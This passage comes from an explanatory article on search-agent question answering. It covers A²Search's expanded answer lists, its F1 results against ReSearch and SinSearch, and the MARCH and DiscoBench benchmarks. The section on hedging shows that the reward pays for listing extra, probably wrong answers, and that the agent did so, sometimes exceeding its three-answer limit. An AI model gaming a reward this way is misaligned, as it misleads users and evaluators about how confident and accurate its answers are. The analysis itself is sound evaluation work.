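| Sony | 0.67 | 0 |
| Warner, Sony | 1 | 0.67 |
| Warner, Sony and a wrong name | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The second column rewards an agent for finding both owners. With only Warner stored, the same response scores lower than Warner alone.

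The researchers trained their agent, A²Search, on the expanded reference lists. But the multi-hop test sets still have one reference answer per question, so the agent's scores on them correspond to the last column. These scores measure how often the agent's list includes the reference answer, with a penalty for extra answers and no credit for valid alternatives.

### Results

With exact matching, the 7B version of A²Search averages 48.4% on the four multi-hop sets, compared with 46.2% for ReSearch-32B, a much larger agent that gives one answer. When a model judges whether each answer matches the reference, the averages are 62.7% and 60.7%.

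A²Search's lead over ReSearch-32B comes from one dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, where it scores 62.3% and ReSearch-32B scores 53.0%. On the other three datasets, A²Search averages 43.8% and ReSearch-32B averages 43.9%. A²Search's training data included 15,000 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, while Chen and colleagues trained ReSearch only on MuSiQue, so exposure to that dataset could explain the lead.

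A better comparison is with SinSearch, a control agent trained on the same questions but with only the original reference answers. The table gives answer-level F1, in percent, for the 7B versions with exact matching.

| Test set | SinSearch | A²Search | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 49.3 | 51.4 | 2.1 |
| TriviaQA | 66.2 | 67.8 | 1.6 |
| PopQA | 50.5 | 52.5 | 2.0 |
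| HotpotQA | 45.6 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 57.6 | 62.3 | 4.7 |
| MuSiQue | 25.4 | 30.1 | 4.7 |
| Bamboogle | 48.8 | 51.7 | 2.9 |

The alternative answers raised the average by 4.0 points on the multi-hop sets and 1.9 points on the single-hop sets. Part of this gain could come from better training, because an agent no longer loses its reward when a good search ends at Sony. Part could come from hedging, where an agent lists a second answer because it is unsure of the first. Hedging should help more on multi-hop questions, because agents get them right less often.

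AmbigQA is a cleaner test of whether the agent finds valid alternative answers. It consists of 2,002 questions from Natural Questions for which people wrote down the other valid answers. A²Search scores 48.1% on AmbigQA and SinSearch scores 44.6%. This suggests some of the improvement is real, though the questions are mostly single-hop.

### Does the reward encourage hedging?

During training, a correctly formatted attempt receives a reward of 0.1 if it matches no reference answer and $0.6 + 0.4F_1$ if it matches at least one. Suppose a question has one right answer, and the agent gives its first guess a 60% chance of being right and its second guess a 20% chance.

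| Response | Expected F1 | Expected training reward |
|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Both guesses | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Listing both guesses lowers the expected test score but raises the expected reward, so training favours a second guess even when the question isn't ambiguous and the guess is probably wrong.

The researchers chose this reward as a compromise. The agent soon learned to write long lists of answers under $0.8 + 0.2F_1$, which barely penalizes extra answers, but gave almost exactly one answer per question under $0.2 + 0.8F_1$.

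Even with the compromise, A²Search gave several answers to 47.1% of MuSiQue questions, although the checking procedure had found alternatives for only 19.7%. On each of the other six sets, it gave several answers 1.7 to 2.5 times as often as the procedure had found alternatives. Its prompt allows at most three answers, but 6.9% of its MuSiQue responses had more. The published average of 2.26 answers per response implies that those longer lists averaged about 11.

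Some of these extra answers may be valid ones that the procedure missed. On AmbigQA, by contrast, A²Search seems to list too few answers. It gave more than one answer to only 22.9% of questions, although people had listed an average of 2.1 answers per question.

### How complete the alternatives are

The procedure can find only answers that at least one of its five agents gave. The agents all searched the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and their developers had trained them to give a single answer. More attempts might uncover more alternatives. With 16 attempts per agent, the procedure found alternatives for 27.6% of the training questions from MuSiQue and 19.3% of those from Natural Questions. On the test questions, with six attempts, the rates were 19.7% and 12.7%. But the training and test questions were different, and the rate for 2WikiMultihopQA was slightly lower with more attempts, so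 the number of attempts may not fully explain the gap.

The choice of models to check the evidence matters too. Of the same 208,829 attempts, o4-mini accepted 20.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 8.5%.

Even the Crowell answer is incomplete. In the published attempt, A²Search made four searches and named Warner and Sony. But its search results also showed that Crowell later released albums on Nonesuch Records and New West Records, and the agent never looked up who owned either label. Listing every valid answer to a question like this requires first deciding which period it refers to.

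### A multi-hop test with two stored answers

Park and colleagues built their benchmark, MARCH, from 2,209 ambiguous MuSiQue questions. Each question has two stored answers, one for each reading. The benchmark's main score is the share of these answers that appear word for word in the agent's response.

With Qwen3-235B, an agent that alternated between reasoning and searching scored 20.98%, the same as the model without search. Park and colleagues' agent, CLARION, lists the possible readings of a question, then searches for evidence on each. It scored 38.73% but took more than twice as long. Two people with web access scored 73.0% on a sample of 60 questions.

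Wording may again explain part of the low scores. The researchers tried to limit stored answers to ten tokens, but a quarter of them have 15 or more. The score also doesn't penalize wrong additions, so it can reward hedging more than answer-level F1 does.

An agent that talks to a user can instead ask what the question means. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a benchmark for search agents that ask for clarification. The seven usual test sets have no simulated user to reply, so an agent that asked which of Crowell's labels the user meant would score zero.
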